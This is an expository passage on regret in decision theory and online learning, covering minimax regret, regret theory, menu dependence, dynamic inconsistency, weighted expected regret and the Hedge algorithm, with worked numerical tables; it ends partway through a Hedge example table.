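# Regret-minimising decision rules for AI agents in unknown environments

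## What regret measures

In decision theory, statistics and machine learning, regret is the difference between the payoff a better choice would have brought and the payoff an agent actually obtained. The agent may be a person placing a bet, a health authority deciding who receives a drug, or a computer program that learns by trial and error which actions work. AI researchers use regret both to train such programs and to judge them, often in environments whose workings are initially unknown to the programs. Regret as a measure does not always coincide with regret in the everyday sense, a painful feeling about a past choice.

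### Acts, states and payoffs

The standard model of a single choice starts from a list of *acts*, the options open to the agent, and a list of *states*, the ways the world might be. Exactly one state is true, and the agent does not know which when it chooses. Each combination of an act and a state has a consequence, and the *payoff* is a number measuring how good that consequence is for the agent. The statistician Leonard Savage set out this model in 1951 with the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella without knowing what the weather will be, as Giocoli (2011) recounts in *From Wald to Savage*.

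*Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno, 2021) uses a slightly larger example with three acts and three states. The payoffs are in dollars, and every dollar counts the same.

| Payoff | State s1 | State s2 | State s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act a1 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Act a2 | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| Act a3 | 4 | 18 | 7 |
| Best payoff in the state | 10 | 30 | 7 |

No act has the highest payoff in every state. An act's regret in a state is the largest payoff in that state's column minus the act's own payoff. In s1 the largest payoff is 10, so the regret is 10 − 10 = 0 for a1, 10 − 1 = 9 for a2 and 10 − 4 = 6 for a3. In s2 the largest payoff is 30, and the regrets are 20 for a1, 0 for a2 and 12 for a3. In s3 it is 7, and the regrets are 5 for a1, 6 for a2 and 0 for a3.

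| Regret | State s1 | State s2 | State s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act a1 | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Act a2 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Act a3 | 6 | 12 | 0 |

In symbols, let u(a, s) be the payoff of act a in state s, and let B(s) be the largest payoff that any available act yields in s. The regret of a in s is then

R(a, s) = B(s) − u(a, s).

The subtraction removes any part of the payoff that the agent's choice could not have changed. Act a1 earns $10 in s1 and act a3 earns only $7 in s3, yet both have zero regret, because no other act would have earned more in either state. *The Foundations of Statistics* by Savage (1972; first published in 1954) illustrates this with a coin puzzle. A player has to guess whether the odd coin among three is a penny or a dime. Whatever the guess, the player pays a tax of 10 if it is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime. A wrong guess costs 8. The tax and the bonus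 each change every payoff in a column of the payoff table by the same amount, so only the 8 appears in the regret table. A high payoff can carry large regret if another act would have earned much more in the same state.

An agent's *prior* is its probability distribution over the states before it sees any evidence. An agent that acts more than once chooses a *policy*, a rule that specifies its next action for anything it may have seen so far. A state can then be an entire environment, meaning a full description of how the world responds to each action the agent might take.

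### A feeling, a rule and a yardstick

Psychologists and economists study regret as an emotion that people anticipate. In theories published in 1982 by David Bell and by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, a person judges an outcome partly by comparing it with what a forgone option would have brought. A person who gives up some expected payoff to avoid that comparison is *regret averse*. The experiments Bonanno reviews suggest that regret depends heavily on knowing how the alternative would have turned out, and that people tend to prefer options that keep them from finding out.

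The formula above comes instead from Savage's 1951 review of a book by Abraham Wald. Wald had recast statistics as the study of what to do under uncertainty, whereas earlier statisticians had asked what to assert. He proposed that a statistician with no prior should choose the act whose worst possible result is best. Savage replaced the payoff in this rule with B(s) − u(a, s), which gives what later writers call minimax regret, the rule that picks the act whose largest possible regret is smallest. The rule does not depend on anyone's feelings. Savage preferred the word "loss" and thought "regret" too "charged with emotion".

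The use of regret to evaluate a learner comes from the study of repeated games. In a 1957 paper, the mathematician James Hannan studied a player who faces the same game over and over. *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010) describes the paper's measure, which compares the player's average result with that of the best single reply to the opponent's moves, weighted by how often the opponent made each one. Few people noticed the paper, and computer scientists working on online learning, in which a program must predict or act while its data are still arriving, rediscovered the same ideas in the 1990s. This kind of regret evaluates a whole course of play after the fact. A program can score well on it without computing regret or being regret averse.

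### Regret against what?

A regret figure means little unless we know what the agent is being compared with. This *benchmark*, B(s) in the formula, is the best payoff available to someone who already knows the state. If a2 is removed from the list of acts, the best payoff in s2 falls from $30 to $18, and the regret of a1 in that state falls from $20 to $8, although a1 still pays $10. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) defines the acts that the agent may choose separately from the acts against which regret is counted, and allows the two lists to differ.

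A benchmark can also be weaker than B(s). Against a2 alone, the agent that takes a1 in s1 has a regret of 1 − 10 = −9, so it did better than the benchmark. Regret can be negative when the benchmark is a fixed act, but not when it is the best act in each state.

When an agent acts repeatedly, its regret can be measured against more benchmarks. Suppose the agent plays a3 three times while the state runs through s1, s2 and s3. It earns 4 + 18 + 7 = 29. With perfect foresight, it would have switched acts each round and earned 47, so its regret against the best sequence is 18. If it had to play the same act every round, its best choice would have been a2, which earns 32 in total, so its regret against the best single act is 3.

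The choice between these benchmarks determines whether an algorithm can guarantee low regret over many rounds. In *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, Blum and Mansour consider an algorithm that chooses among N actions in each of T rounds and suffers a loss between 0 and 1 each time. They show that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below T(1 − 1/N) against the best sequence of actions in hindsight. An adversary who knows the algorithm's probabilities can give a loss of 0 to the action the algorithm is least likely to take and a loss of 1 to all the others. That action has a probability of at most 1/N, so the algorithm's expected loss is at least 1 − 1/N per round, while the best sequence loses nothing. Against the best single action, however, known algorithms keep regret below 2√(T ln N), whatever the adversary does. With ten actions and a thousand rounds, the two bounds are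 900 and about 96.

Blum and Mansour motivate the easier benchmark with the example of a designer who sells an algorithm to a client and wants to avoid the embarrassment of learning later that some simple alternative would have done much better. The example also shows the limit of such guarantees, since an algorithm can have almost no regret and still perform badly if every simple alternative performs badly in the client's environment.

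### When regret changes the choice

Suppose now that the agent trusts a single prior p. Averaging the regret of act a over the states gives

Σ p(s) R(a, s) = Σ p(s) B(s) − Σ p(s) u(a, s).

The sum containing B(s) does not depend on the act a, so the act with the smallest expected regret is also the act with the largest expected payoff. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) gives this derivation, and *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) states the same equivalence for costs.

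Bonanno's table can illustrate the result with a prior that assigns probability 0.6 to s1 and 0.2 each to s2 and s3. The table below lists each act's expected payoff and expected regret under this prior, along with some other quantities an agent might use to choose.

| Act | Expected payoff | Expected regret | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Expected squared regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 8.4 | 5.0 | 2 | 20 | 85.0 |
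| a2 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 1 | 9 | 55.8 |
| a3 | 7.4 | 6.0 | 4 | 12 | 50.4 |

Expected payoff and expected regret add up to 13.4, the expected value of B(s), in every row, so the act with the highest expected payoff, a1, also has the lowest expected regret. No choice of act can reduce expected regret below a1's 5.0. This remaining regret comes from not knowing the state, and 5.0 is the most expected payoff the agent should give up to learn the state before choosing.

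The same argument covers policies. *Bayesian regret* is how far a learner's expected payoff, averaged over a prior, falls short of that of an agent that knew the true environment from the start. The informed agent's expected payoff does not depend on the learner's policy, so a learner that minimises Bayesian regret should behave like one that maximises expected total payoff under the same prior. Regret is still a useful measure of performance, since it separates the loss due to ignorance from the harshness of the environment, but minimising it does not change what the learner should do. The argument assumes that the agent's behaviour does not affect the benchmark or the probabilities of the states. If the environment reacts to the agent, the sum containing B(s) may vary with a, and the equivalence can fail.

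It also stops applying when the agent has no prior it trusts. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes two ways to look for an act that does tolerably well in every state. One is maximin, which picks the act with the best worst payoff and selects a3 in the table. The other is minimax regret, which selects a2 because its payoff in every state is within 9 of the best available. Under the prior used above, a2 has the lowest expected payoff of the three acts, but that counts against choosing it only if the agent had good reason to rely on that prior.

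Even with a trusted prior, regret can change the choice if it enters the calculation non-linearly. Squaring each regret before averaging gives large regrets more weight. For example, a1's regret of 20 in s2 becomes 400, and the rule now chooses a3. The proof no longer applies because the square of B(s) − u(a, s) contains the product of the two terms, so the benchmark's contribution depends on the action and can't be dropped as a constant.

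*Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2022) applies expected squared regret to a planner who uses trial data to decide how much of a population to treat. In one example, a trial has 100 successes and 99 failures, and leaving people untreated yields zero. The usual rule follows the average result, so it treats everybody, but it would treat nobody if one success had been a failure. A rule that minimises the worst-case expected squared regret treats 54% of the population in the first case and 46% in the second. Under squared regret, even a planner with a prior will generally treat only a fraction of the population, whereas under ordinary expected regret the planner would treat everybody or nobody.

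This caution raises average regret, as Kitagawa and colleagues found in a simulation. A treatment has a true average benefit of 1, and the planner sees one noisy measurement of it. A planner who follows the sign of the measurement makes the wrong decision about 16% of the time, with a regret of 1 each time. The squared-regret rule reduces the chance of a regret above 0.95 to only 1.4%, but it raises average regret from 0.16 to 0.21. If the payoffs already express everything the planner cares about, that increase is simply a loss. Kitagawa and colleagues see no compelling reason to look at the average alone, since a planner may also care how widely the results vary.

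### What the agent can see

All these calculations use the complete payoff table, but an agent in the middle of a problem may know much less. Savage raised this difficulty as a second complaint about the word "regret", because it suggests that the agent finds out how large its loss was, which Savage thought was not typical.

Bonanno supposes that the agent knows the table but learns only its own payoff. If it takes a1 and receives $10, its regret is 0 if the state is s1 and 20 if the state is s2. If it takes a2 and receives $1, it knows that it chose badly, but not whether its regret is 9 or 6. Only a3 pays a different amount in each state, so the agent can infer the state, and therefore its regret, from the payoff. Bonanno assumes that people feel no regret unless they know that a particular alternative would have been better. On that assumption, an agent that takes a1 and receives $10 feels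 no regret, even if the state is s2 and its regret in the table is 20.

An agent in an unknown environment does not have the payoff table. In one of Blum and Mansour's examples, a commuter finds out how long the chosen road took but not how long another road would have taken. In harder cases the agent may not see its own payoff either. An experimenter who built the environment can compute the agent's regret exactly, while the agent can at best estimate it. Whether the agent can use regret to choose its actions, as well as be evaluated by it, therefore depends on which parts of the formula it can observe: the payoff it received, the state that produced that payoff, or the payoff the benchmark would have earned.

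## Minimax regret and anticipated regret in a single choice

An agent with no prior it trusts can choose the act with the smallest maximum regret (minimax regret) or the act with the best worst-case payoff (maximin). The two rules can disagree even when there are only two acts and two states.

| Act | Payoff in s1 | Payoff in s2 | Regret in s1 | Regret in s2 | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
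| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

Maximin picks B, whose payoff is at least 4, while A's may be 0. Minimax regret picks A, which never falls more than 5 short of the best available payoff, while B may fall 6 short. These comparisons assume the agent doesn't randomise. If it could choose A with probability 6/11 and B otherwise, its expected regret would be about 2.7 in either state.

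### Why planners use minimax regret

Savage called maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst-case outcome, "ultra-pessimistic" and insisted that minimax regret was not, according to lecture slides from cemmap, a British research centre for econometrics. The difference between the rules matters most when one state is bad whatever the agent does. Suppose a planner is deciding how much electricity capacity to build, and every decision turns out badly in one scenario. Maximin then chooses based only on the small differences between decisions in that scenario, even if a slightly worse decision there would do far better in all the others. Regret excludes any loss that no decision could have avoided.

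*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* gives this as one reason for the rule's popularity in energy planning, flood defence and waste management. Another is that a public body can follow the rule without choosing probabilities, a choice that might expose it to accusations of favouring one company over another. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend the rule for elected officials, who may have to justify a decision afterwards.

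Minimax regret can also do well on average. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* simulates an agent choosing among three acts in two equally likely states, with every cost drawn at random between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst-case cost gives an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret gives 0.329. An agent that knew the states were equally likely and minimised expected cost would average 0.325, so ignoring the probabilities makes minimax regret only slightly worse here. The gap could be much larger if one of the states were extremely unlikely, because neither worst-case rule would give that state any less weight.

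The minimax answer therefore depends heavily on which states are listed. When a planner chooses n continuous quantities, such as the capacities of n power stations, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer. A planner who avoids choosing arbitrary probabilities may instead rely on an equally arbitrary choice of a few extreme scenarios.

### The objection from irrelevant alternatives

Now add a third act, C, which pays 0 in s1 and 12 in s2.

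| Act | Payoff in s1 | Payoff in s2 | Regret in s1 | Regret in s2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Adding C changes the minimax regret choice from A to B, even though the agent does not take C. This is *menu dependence*, meaning that the ranking of two acts depends on which other acts are available. Maximin picks B with or without C.

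The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret on these grounds in 1954. The argument runs as follows:

1. Whether A is a better choice than B depends only on what each would pay in each state and on what the agent knows about the states.
2. Adding C changes neither the payoffs of A and B nor what the agent knows about the states.
3. So if A is the right choice from A and B, B cannot be the right choice from A, B and C.
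4. Minimax regret chooses A from the smaller menu and B from the larger one, so a rational agent should not follow it.

Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, give an example in which the change looks odd. A robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes has fallen down some stairs, and either one or ten of them are broken. The client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. Continuing the delivery has a payoff of 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Going back for new cupcakes has a payoff of 0. Opening the container to check reduces the payoff by 4,999 but lets the robot then choose the better of the two, for a total of 5,001 or −4,999. The largest regret is 10,000 for continuing, 10,000 for going back and 4,999 for checking, so the robot checks. Now suppose it can also take a gamble with a payoff of 20,000 if one is broken and −20,000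 if ten are. The largest regret is still 10,000 for continuing but rises to 14,999 for checking, so the robot continues without checking, even though it does not take the gamble.

Defenders of minimax regret argue that the choice between A and B should also depend on what else is available. With C on the menu, the agent could earn 12 in s2, so by taking A it risks missing out on 12 rather than 5. If the agent aims to stay close to the best achievable result in every state, this is a good reason to reconsider A.

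The defence of minimax regret has to rest on the aim of staying close to the best available payoff. A menu can also be evidence about the state. For example, if a well-informed firm offers C, that may suggest s2 is likely. But this doesn't favour minimax regret in particular, because an agent that maximises expected payoff would use that evidence too. It also doesn't apply to the table, where C's presence reveals nothing about the state.

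Even an agent with that aim needs to decide which acts belong in the benchmark. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* warns that companies competing for a contract could exploit menu dependence. The company behind B could take the contract from A by also submitting C, a bid it expects to lose. A planner could prevent this by fixing the benchmark acts before the bids arrive, so that the regrets of A and B would not depend on which other bids were submitted.

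### What the axioms require

The mathematician John Milnor compared rules of this kind by listing conditions that a reasonable rule might satisfy and checking which rules satisfy them. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, began this line of work, and Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, give an updated version. They start from six conditions that maximin and minimax regret both meet:

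- The agent can rank all the acts on a menu without cycles.
- The labels of acts and states make no difference.
- An act that pays more in every state is better.
- The ranking does not jump when payoffs change by tiny amounts.
- Splitting a state into two with identical payoffs changes nothing.
- If two acts are equally good, tossing a coin between them is at least as good as either.

These conditions already exclude the alternative of treating all states as equally likely. With A and B alone, that approach gives A an average payoff of 5 and B 4.5. If s2 is split into two states, such as "s2 on a weekday" and "s2 at a weekend", the averages become 3.3 and 4.7, and the choice switches to B. Such redescriptions do not affect minimax regret or maximin.

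Adding an act never changes how maximin ranks the others. It can change how minimax regret ranks them, but only if the new act is the unique best act in some state. For example, adding an act that yields 3 in s1 and 5 in s2 would leave the regrets of A and B unchanged, whereas adding C changes them because C yields 12 in s2, more than any other act.

Minimax regret is unaffected by payoffs that the agent cannot influence. Suppose that the agent receives an extra 10 in s2 whatever it does. A now gives 10 in both states, and B gives 4 in s1 and 15 in s2, so maximin switches from B to A. The regrets stay the same, so minimax regret still picks A. Puppe and Schlag's version of this condition is that if there is some probability that the agent's choice will have no effect, what it would receive in that case should not influence the choice. They prove that minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies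 this condition, the six shared ones and the weaker condition on added acts.

The disagreement is therefore about whether it is worse for a choice to depend on irrelevant acts that the agent does not take, as it can under minimax regret, or on irrelevant payments that the agent cannot influence, as it can under maximin. Maximising expected payoff avoids both problems but requires a prior.

Others have reached minimax regret from slightly different axioms. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* credits Takashi Hayashi with a set of axioms, published in 2008, that only regret-based rules can satisfy, and Jörg Stoye with eight axioms that only minimax regret satisfies. Two of Stoye's axioms limit the influence of added acts. One requires that adding an act the agent does not choose leave the decision unchanged if, in each state, some existing act does at least as well. The other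 requires the same if the existing acts all have the same outcome in every state. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) also treats failures of independence of irrelevant alternatives, the basis of Chernoff's objection, as the behavioural mark of an agent that has no single probability distribution in mind.

Such theorems show what an agent commits itself to by adopting minimax regret, but the agent still has to find the axioms convincing. The proofs also assume that acts can be mixed at random, which may not be feasible. Puppe and Schlag show that the payoffs possible in different states have to overlap as well. If a firm always earns more in a boom than in a recession, for example, a rule can ignore one of the two states and still satisfy every axiom. *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (Nordbrock, 1974) lists eight desirable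 properties and notes that none of the common criteria has all of them. An iterated form of minimax regret has all eight, but only for decision problems that meet further conditions.

### Regret theory

*Regret theory* describes a person who knows the probabilities and expects to feel regret or relief once the result is in. Bell, Peter Fishburn, and the team of Loomes and Sugden developed it independently and all published versions in 1982. In *The history of 'Regret Theory'*, Sugden (2015) traces his collaboration with Loomes to a tea break at which Loomes asked why economists treat transitivity as an axiom of rationality. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Sugden replied that it had no real justification, since Savage's minimax regret was a consistent way of reasoning and could produce cyclic preferences.

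Liu (2021), in *Regret theory under fear of the unknown*, sets out the standard formulation. Suppose that a person chooses act f and rejects act g, and that in state i the two acts have utilities f(i) and g(i). The person's overall utility in that state is

f(i) + R(f(i) − g(i)).

R is an increasing function with R(0) = 0. It adds something when the chosen act did better than the rejected one and subtracts something when it did worse. Choosing g and rejecting f would give g(i) + R(g(i) − f(i)). The difference between the two depends only on x = f(i) − g(i) and equals

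Q(x) = x + R(x) − R(−x).

The person chooses f if the average of Q(f(i) − g(i)), weighted by the probabilities of the states, is positive. If Q is linear, this is the same as maximising expected utility. Under regret aversion, Q grows more than proportionally, so one difference of 2 counts for more than two differences of 1.

The theory predicts that people care about which outcomes occur together. Han Bleichrodt presented a test of this, published by Loomes in 1988, at the 2015 event where Sugden spoke. One bet pays £a on tickets 1 to 40 out of 100, and the other pays £12 on 60 of the tickets. When the £12 tickets were numbers 41 to 100, the two bets were equally attractive at a = £17.52. When they were numbers 1 to 60, a had to be £22.58. An expected-utility maximiser would give the same answer both times, since each bet offers the same prizes with the same probabilities in both layouts.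 A regret-averse person would accept a lower a in the first layout, where the largest possible regret is choosing the £12 bet and missing out on the full £a. In the second, anyone who misses £a this way still wins £12. The second layout also splits the £12 prize across two columns of the table, which may have made it look more valuable, so regret may not account for the whole difference.

Experiments on feedback are harder to explain by layout. In a series that Bonanno reviews, Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues gave people a choice between a risky gamble and a safer one. Participants always expected to learn the result of the gamble they chose. Those who would learn the safer gamble's result whichever they chose tended to choose the safer one, and those who would always learn the risky gamble's result tended to choose the risky one. A general dislike of risk would not produce both patterns.

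Feedback can change the choice under minimax regret too if, as Bonanno assumes, only regret the agent knows about counts. In the three-act table from the previous section, an agent that sees only its own payoff never learns that a1 has caused a regret of 20. The largest regret that counts for a1 is then 5, compared with 9 for a2 and 12 for a3, so the rule picks a1 instead of a2.

Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* suggests that expected utility seems to fail because money alone does not describe an outcome. A person may reasonably give up some money to avoid a sense of loss. The designers of a program without such feelings would need another reason to include the regret term R.

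### Cycles and the money pump

Consider three equally likely states and three acts that pay 1, 2 and 3 in different orders.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Each act has an expected payoff of 2. A's payoff is 1 lower than B's in two states and 2 higher in the third. If Q(2) is more than twice Q(1), the single large difference outweighs the two small ones, and A beats B. For the same reason, B beats C and C beats A, so the preferences form a cycle.

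With Q(x) = x² for gains and −x² for losses, A still beats B after each of B's payoffs rises by 0.1. B then offers equal chances of 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1, against 1, 2 and 3 for A, so B gives a better chance of reaching any given payoff. Someone who considered only the payoffs and their probabilities would never prefer A.

Minimax regret produces the same cycle when applied to two acts at a time. Between A and B, the largest regret is 1 for A and 2 for B, and the other two pairs follow the same pattern. With all three acts on the menu, the largest regret is 2 for each, so they tie. Within any fixed menu, minimax regret gives each act a single number, so a cycle is impossible. *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory* (Sugden, 1993) gives regret theory a similar structure. For two acts, its axioms resemble those Savage used to derive expected utility, but they omit transitivity. With more acts,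 the preference between any two depends on the others available.

The standard objection to cycles is that they let someone use the agent as a *money pump*. Suppose the agent holds A. A trader offers to replace it with C for a fee of 0.1, and the agent accepts because C beats A by more than the fee. The agent then pays another 0.1 to replace C with B, and another 0.1 to replace B with A. It ends up with A again and has lost 0.3 in every state.

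The pump works only if the agent treats each offer as a fresh choice between two acts. If it instead uses minimax regret and keeps in the benchmark every option it has had, it still makes the first trade, which leaves it with C minus 0.1. When the trader offers B for total fees of 0.2, A is still in the benchmark, and the largest regret is 1.9 for keeping C and 2.2 for switching to B. The agent refuses, having lost only 0.1. An agent that foresaw all the offers would never plan to accept all three, because keeping A would leave it 0.3 better off in every state.

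A defender of regret theory can also argue that the preferences are not really cyclic. Receiving 1 from A after turning down B may feel different from receiving 1 from A after turning down C, so the preferences concern different outcomes. But if we may always describe outcomes this finely, no pattern of choices can violate transitivity. The argument also does not work for an agent whose payoffs already cover everything it cares about. Such an agent has to rely on remembering its past options or keeping to a plan, and minimising regret does not by itself guarantee either.

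### Plans that the agent later drops

Halpern and Leung's later *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* shows how minimax regret can lead to procrastination. A student has an exam in two days and doesn't know whether it will be hard or easy. Studying on both days is worthwhile only if the exam is hard. Playing is enjoyable, but not studying at all leaves the student worse off if the exam is hard. The numbers below fit the conditions of their example.

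| Plan | Payoff if hard | Payoff if easy | Regret if hard | Regret if easy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Play both days | 1 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

On the first day, the student decides to play and then study. On the second day, she can no longer study on both days. If she compares only the two remaining plans, the best payoff in the hard case is 4 instead of 10. The largest regret is now 4 for studying (if the exam is easy) and 3 for playing (if it is hard). She therefore plays again, although she has learned nothing about the exam, and ends up with the plan that had the largest regret on the first day. This is *dynamic inconsistency*, in which an agent's rule leads it to abandon a plan that the same rule recommended.

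If she keeps the lost plan in the benchmark, the regrets on the second day are still 6 for studying and 9 for playing, as in the table, so she studies as planned. Halpern and Leung prove that any agent that learns nothing new and always measures regret against the same set of plans never has reason to drop a plan it once considered best. Each plan's regret stays the same as other plans become unavailable, so the best plan remains the best while it is available.

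Some philosophers and economists consider it irrational to care about options that no longer exist. They think an agent should make the same choice in any two situations with the same possible futures. Halpern and Leung respond with two problems that have different best plans at the outset but become identical after the first move. An agent that ignores lost options must then act the same way in both, so it abandons its original plan in one of them.

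Another remedy is to predict one's own future choices. A student who knew that she would not study on the second day if she played on the first would rule out "play, then study". Of the remaining plans, studying on both days has the lower maximum regret, 8 against 9, so she would start studying at once. This makes her consistent, but her maximum regret is 8 instead of the 6 she could have had by keeping to her first plan.

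New information can cause reversals even if the benchmark stays fixed. To see how, suppose the agent has a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that it cannot narrow down to one. The minimax expected regret rule judges each act by its largest expected regret across the set. A version of this rule is used as a training objective for AI agents. The rule gives the same choices as maximising expected payoff if the set contains only one distribution, and the same choices as minimax regret if it contains every possible distribution.

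Suppose an agent can take either a certain 3 or a ticket that pays 9 with probability 0.3. Its expected regret is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 if it takes the money and 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 if it takes the ticket, so it plans to take the money. Before choosing, it will see a light that is green or red with equal probability, but it does not know how the light relates to the ticket. If the light is green, the ticket's chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 0.6. The largest expected regret is now 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 for the money and 3 for the ticket, so the agent takes the ticket. The same is true if the light is red, so the agent could have known in advance that it would change its mind whichever colour it saw.

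Halpern and Leung identify the conditions on the agent's beliefs that prevent this when the benchmark is fixed. The main condition, which they adapt from earlier work on *rectangularity*, requires that beliefs about what the agent will observe combine freely with beliefs about what would follow from each observation. The ticket example violates it. The chance of winning could be 0.6 after green or after red, but not both, because the overall chance is 0.3. To satisfy the condition, the agent would have to allow for both at once, and so for an overall chance as high as 0.6. It would then choose the ticket from the start and be consistent, but only by ignoring that the ticket wins 30% of the time. They acknowledge that rectangularity often fails in practice. Agents that maximise expected payoff under a single prior don't face this problem.

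### Weighting probabilities by evidence

Credal sets can also be slow to reflect evidence. Suppose a passer-by tells the cupcake robot that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. This should make it more confident that only one is broken. But if the robot updates each distribution in its set separately, one still assigns probability 1 to one cupcake being broken, and the other assigns probability 1 to ten being broken, so the largest expected regrets don't change. Even if the first 990 cupcakes were intact, the robot would still pay 4,999 to check.

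Halpern and Leung's rule, *minimax weighted expected regret*, gives each distribution a weight between 0 and 1, with weight 1 for the most credible. The robot multiplies an act's expected regret under each distribution by that distribution's weight, and the largest result is the act's score. It chooses the act with the lowest score. After an observation, it multiplies each weight by the observation's probability under that distribution, then rescales the weights so that the highest is 1 again.

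Both hypotheses about the cupcakes start with weight 1, so the robot checks at first. The probability that the first 100 cupcakes are intact is 0.9 if one is broken and about 0.35 if ten are. After the passer-by's report, the weight of the ten-broken hypothesis falls to 0.35/0.9, or about 0.39. The largest weighted regret of continuing falls from 10,000 to about 3,900, while that of checking stays at 4,999, so the robot now continues with the delivery.

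The weights differ from a prior because the robot takes the largest weighted regret instead of adding the regrets up. A robot that gave each hypothesis a probability of one half and maximised expected payoff would only just prefer to check. Raising the probability of one broken cupcake to 0.51 would make it continue, and lowering it to 0.49 would make it go back. With weights, the robot keeps checking until the evidence is about twice as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. This caution seems reasonable if the robot had no real basis for choosing one half.

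If the same process generates all the observations, the weights of distributions that fit it poorly shrink towards zero, and the rule approaches maximising expected payoff. Evidence can also reduce worst-case regret without any weights. *Decision-Making Under Complete Uncertainty* (Atanasov, Mallmann-Trenn and Seven, 2025) shows that the worst-case regret of an agent that picks the best-rated product shrinks as ratings accumulate equally for every product.

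Weighting does not remove menu dependence, since the robot still computes regret from the acts on its menu. It also does not prevent the reversal in the ticket example, where every distribution gives the green light a probability of one half and the weights never change. The method depends on a stable environment, and Halpern and Leung warn against using it when, for example, each toss may involve a coin with a different bias, because a distribution that fitted the earlier tosses well may then predict the next one poorly.

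## Regret over repeated choices

The weights in Halpern and Leung's rule are useful only if the environment stays the same from one observation to the next. An agent that chooses repeatedly from the same list of actions does not need that assumption if it measures regret against the best single action, because some algorithms keep that regret low whatever an adversary does.

### External regret

Research on repeated choice usually counts losses instead of payoffs. A loss is a number from 0 to 1, with 0 the best, so a payoff of 0.7 on the same scale is a loss of 0.3. In each of T rounds, the agent picks one of N actions, and every action has its own loss in that round. The agent's *external regret* is

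R(T) = (the agent's total loss) − (the total loss of the best single action).

The best single action is the one with the smallest total loss over all T rounds, so the agent cannot know which it is while playing. Comparing the agent's loss with that action's loss assumes that the losses in each round would have been the same whatever the agent had done. Policy regret drops this assumption, and swap regret uses a more demanding benchmark.

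Regret is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Orabona (2019) calls an algorithm with sublinear regret "no-regret" in *Online Learning*, although its total regret may keep growing. For example, if regret after T rounds is √T, total regret rises from 100 after 10,000 rounds to 1,000 after a million, while regret per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

Hannan proved in 1957 that no-regret procedures exist, and game theorists still call the property *Hannan consistency*. The procedure had to involve chance.

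### Why the agent has to randomise

*Follow the leader*, the natural rule of playing whichever action has the smallest total loss so far, can do much worse than playing one action throughout. Suppose two actions have losses of (0.5, 0) in the first round, and then their losses alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0). After the first round the second action has the smaller total loss, so the agent plays it and loses 1. The first action now has the smaller total, so the agent switches and loses 1 again. Over 10,000 rounds the agent loses at least 9,999, while either action alone would have lost about 5,000.

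Orabona shows that if an agent's rule doesn't use randomness, an adversary who knows the rule can force the agent to have high regret. With two actions, the adversary can work out which one the agent will choose next, give it a loss of 1 and give the other a loss of 0. After T rounds the agent has lost T. The two actions' losses add up to T, so the better one has lost at most T/2, and the agent's regret is at least T/2.

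In game theory, the counterpart of follow the leader is *fictitious play*, in which a player always makes the best reply to the opponent's past moves. It is not Hannan consistent either, but small changes can make it so. Li and Tewari (2016), in *Sampled Fictitious Play is Hannan Consistent*, prove that it becomes Hannan consistent if the player replies to a random sample of past rounds instead of all of them.

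Randomness is not always necessary. In one of Orabona's examples, a player guesses a number between 0 and 1 each round, an adversary reveals another number, and the player's loss is the squared difference. Follow the leader here means guessing the average of the adversary's past numbers. Its regret is at most 4 + 4 ln T, or about 41 after 10,000 rounds, even if the adversary sees each guess before choosing. The average moves less and less over time, so the adversary cannot make the player swing from one extreme to the other.

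An agent with two separate actions cannot choose anything between them, but it can gradually shift its probability of choosing each one. The adversary may know these probabilities and everything the agent has done so far, but it must fix the losses for each round before the agent randomly draws its action.

### The Hedge algorithm

*Hedge*, also known as multiplicative weights, is the standard way to shift the probabilities. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) credits it to work by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth and by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire in the 1990s. It assumes that the agent sees the losses of all the actions after each round, and it works as follows:

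1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. Choose an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. Observe the loss of every action.
4. Multiply each action's weight by a fixed factor below 1, raised to the power of that action's loss. Then return to step 2.

Suppose there are two actions, and each unit of loss halves the weight of the action that incurs it. The losses over three rounds are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

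| Round | Weights | Probabilities | Losses | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1, 0 | 1/3 |
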